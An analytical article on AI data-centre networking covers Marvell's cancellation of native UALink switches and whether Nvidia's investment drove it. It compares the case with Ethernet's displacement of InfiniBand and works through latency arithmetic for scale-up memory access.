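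Marvell changed its plans when it reported results in December. It stopped developing native UALink switches and will concentrate on UALoE, ESUN and other Ethernet designs for scale-up networks, according to *UALink adopters drop the technology as Marvell cancels native UALink switches* (Shilov, 2026). Murphy told investors that "Ethernet always wins", a saying in the networking business.

The decision leaves UALink with one fewer switch maker. Amazon had planned to move Trainium3 to UALink switches eventually, and can still buy them from Astera Labs if it delivers. But a buyer with only one supplier for an open standard is not much better off than a buyer of NVLink. It may even be worse off, because Nvidia will keep making NVLink for its own GPUs, while a small supplier might cancel a product that sells badly.

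UALink could outlast its native switches. UALoE keeps UALink's method of reading and writing memory but sends the data over Ethernet, so accelerator designers can still use some of their UALink work.

### Whether Nvidia's investment caused the cancellation

Nvidia invested $2 billion in Marvell, and eight months later Marvell gave up a product designed to compete with NVLink. The two events may be connected. The Next Web had suggested in April that Nvidia's investments might slow UALink.

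Nvidia's investment is a poor explanation for Marvell's shift from native UALink to UALoE and ESUN. If Marvell had wanted to protect NVLink, it would have cut back on all the alternatives. UALoE and ESUN are probably more dangerous to Nvidia than native UALink was, because AMD is using UALoE in the rack that competes most directly with Nvidia's, and Ethernet switches have several established suppliers.

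The order of events also suggests a different explanation, that Marvell followed its likely customers away from UALink. AMD, UALink's most important backer, had settled on Ethernet hardware for the first Helios systems before Nvidia bought its Marvell shares. That left makers of native UALink switches without their most obvious early customer. Meta and Microsoft were also working on ESUN by then. Shilov describes UALink's adopters as dropping the technology, which fits this explanation.

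Broadcom is a useful comparison because it left the group behind UALink in 2024 and backed Ethernet without any investment from Nvidia. The comparison is imperfect because Broadcom had a large Ethernet business to protect. Marvell also has an Ethernet switch business, though a smaller one, and would have had to pay for a separate line of UALink chips with few certain buyers.

Nvidia could still have had some effect. Marvell can now offer NVLink Fusion to customers who want something other than Ethernet, which makes a third option less valuable. This would be true even without the $2 billion investment. Nvidia could also have pressured Marvell privately, but its small stake gives it little influence, and there is no public evidence that it asked for the cancellation.

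What other switch makers do will be a better test of whether Nvidia's investment influenced Marvell's turn to Ethernet. If companies without Nvidia money sell native UALink chips in large numbers in 2027, Marvell's decision will look strange and the suspicion will be worth revisiting. If they also turn to Ethernet, Marvell's decision can be explained without the investment.

### The precedent of InfiniBand

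InfiniBand, the specialised scale-out network that Nvidia acquired with Mellanox in 2020, is a good recent example of Murphy's saying about Ethernet. It had lower delay than ordinary Ethernet and was designed not to lose packets. InfiniBand was still the leading choice for connecting large AI clusters in 2023, but Ethernet had overtaken it by 2025.

Ethernet caught up with InfiniBand partly by adopting its most useful feature, remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets a network card place data straight into another machine's memory without involving that machine's CPU. In 2024 Meta described two clusters with 24,576 Nvidia GPUs each, one using InfiniBand and the other Ethernet with RDMA. After tuning, Meta got equivalent performance from both. With so little difference in speed, buyers had good reasons to prefer Ethernet. Several companies sold it, and data-centre staff already knew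 how to run it.

Scale-up networks resemble this history in some ways. Nvidia is again the only supplier of the specialised switches, and Ethernet companies are again adding the missing features. The credits in Broadcom's design, for example, are an old InfiniBand technique. Ethernet also has the same financial advantage as before, because a company can sell one family of switch chips for both scale-up and scale-out networks, spreading the development cost over far more units.

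But Ethernet has not replaced PCIe, which still connects CPUs to accelerators and storage inside almost every server, decades after Ethernet became the standard between servers. A scale-up network has some of the same duties as PCIe, so the InfiniBand comparison is less reliable.

#### Memory access inside a rack

A delay of a few microseconds hardly matters for the large transfers between racks, but a core that reads one number from another chip's memory may be idle until the number arrives.

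Hardware can hide the delay by making many requests at once. The amount of data that must be on its way at any moment, if the link is to stay full, equals the bandwidth multiplied by the delay. For a link with Rubin's 1.5 TB/s each way and a round trip of one microsecond, with reads of 256 bytes:

1.5 TB/s × 1 microsecond = 1.5 megabytes

1.5 megabytes ÷ 256 bytes ≈ 5,900 reads in progress

If the round trip takes three microseconds, the accelerator has to keep track of about 17,600 reads at once. That takes more circuits and memory on the chip, and the program has to have that many independent reads to make. Over a 200 GB/s scale-out connection with a one-microsecond round trip, about 800 reads would be enough. A small difference in delay therefore matters more in a scale-up network, and Ethernet has to come closer to NVLink's delay than it had to come to InfiniBand's.

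How much Ethernet's extra delay matters depends on the accelerator. If its designer allows only the DMA engines to use the network, the accelerator will mostly copy large blocks, and the delay will matter less. Microsoft chose standard Ethernet for Maia 200 and designed the chip and its software together, so it could arrange the work to suit the network. An accelerator whose cores constantly read each other's memory would gain more from NVLink or native UALink.

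#### Who is free to choose

Buyers of Nvidia GPUs could replace InfiniBand with Ethernet by changing the network cards and switches. They cannot replace NVLink this way, because Nvidia builds it into the GPU and sells no version that uses UALink or scale-up Ethernet instead. Even if Ethernet improves, racks of Nvidia GPUs will use NVLink unless Nvidia offers an alternative.

Open networks are a way around NVLink only for companies that use other accelerators, either AMD's or their own. These are the companies NVLink Fusion is meant to attract. A hyperscaler planning a chip for 2028 can ask Marvell to design it for Ethernet or for NVLink, and Marvell gets the design work in both cases. The choice becomes much harder to reverse once the chip is finished. Putting the network connection on a separate chiplet leaves some flexibility, but the customer would still have to change the switches, cabling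 and much of the software.

Even if hyperscalers settle on Ethernet for their custom accelerators, Nvidia can still compete to supply the switches, though against several rivals and probably at lower margins than it earns on NVLink. When customers turned away from InfiniBand, Nvidia kept many of them by selling them its own Spectrum-X Ethernet switches. It also helped start ESUN in 2025, alongside Broadcom, AMD and Marvell.
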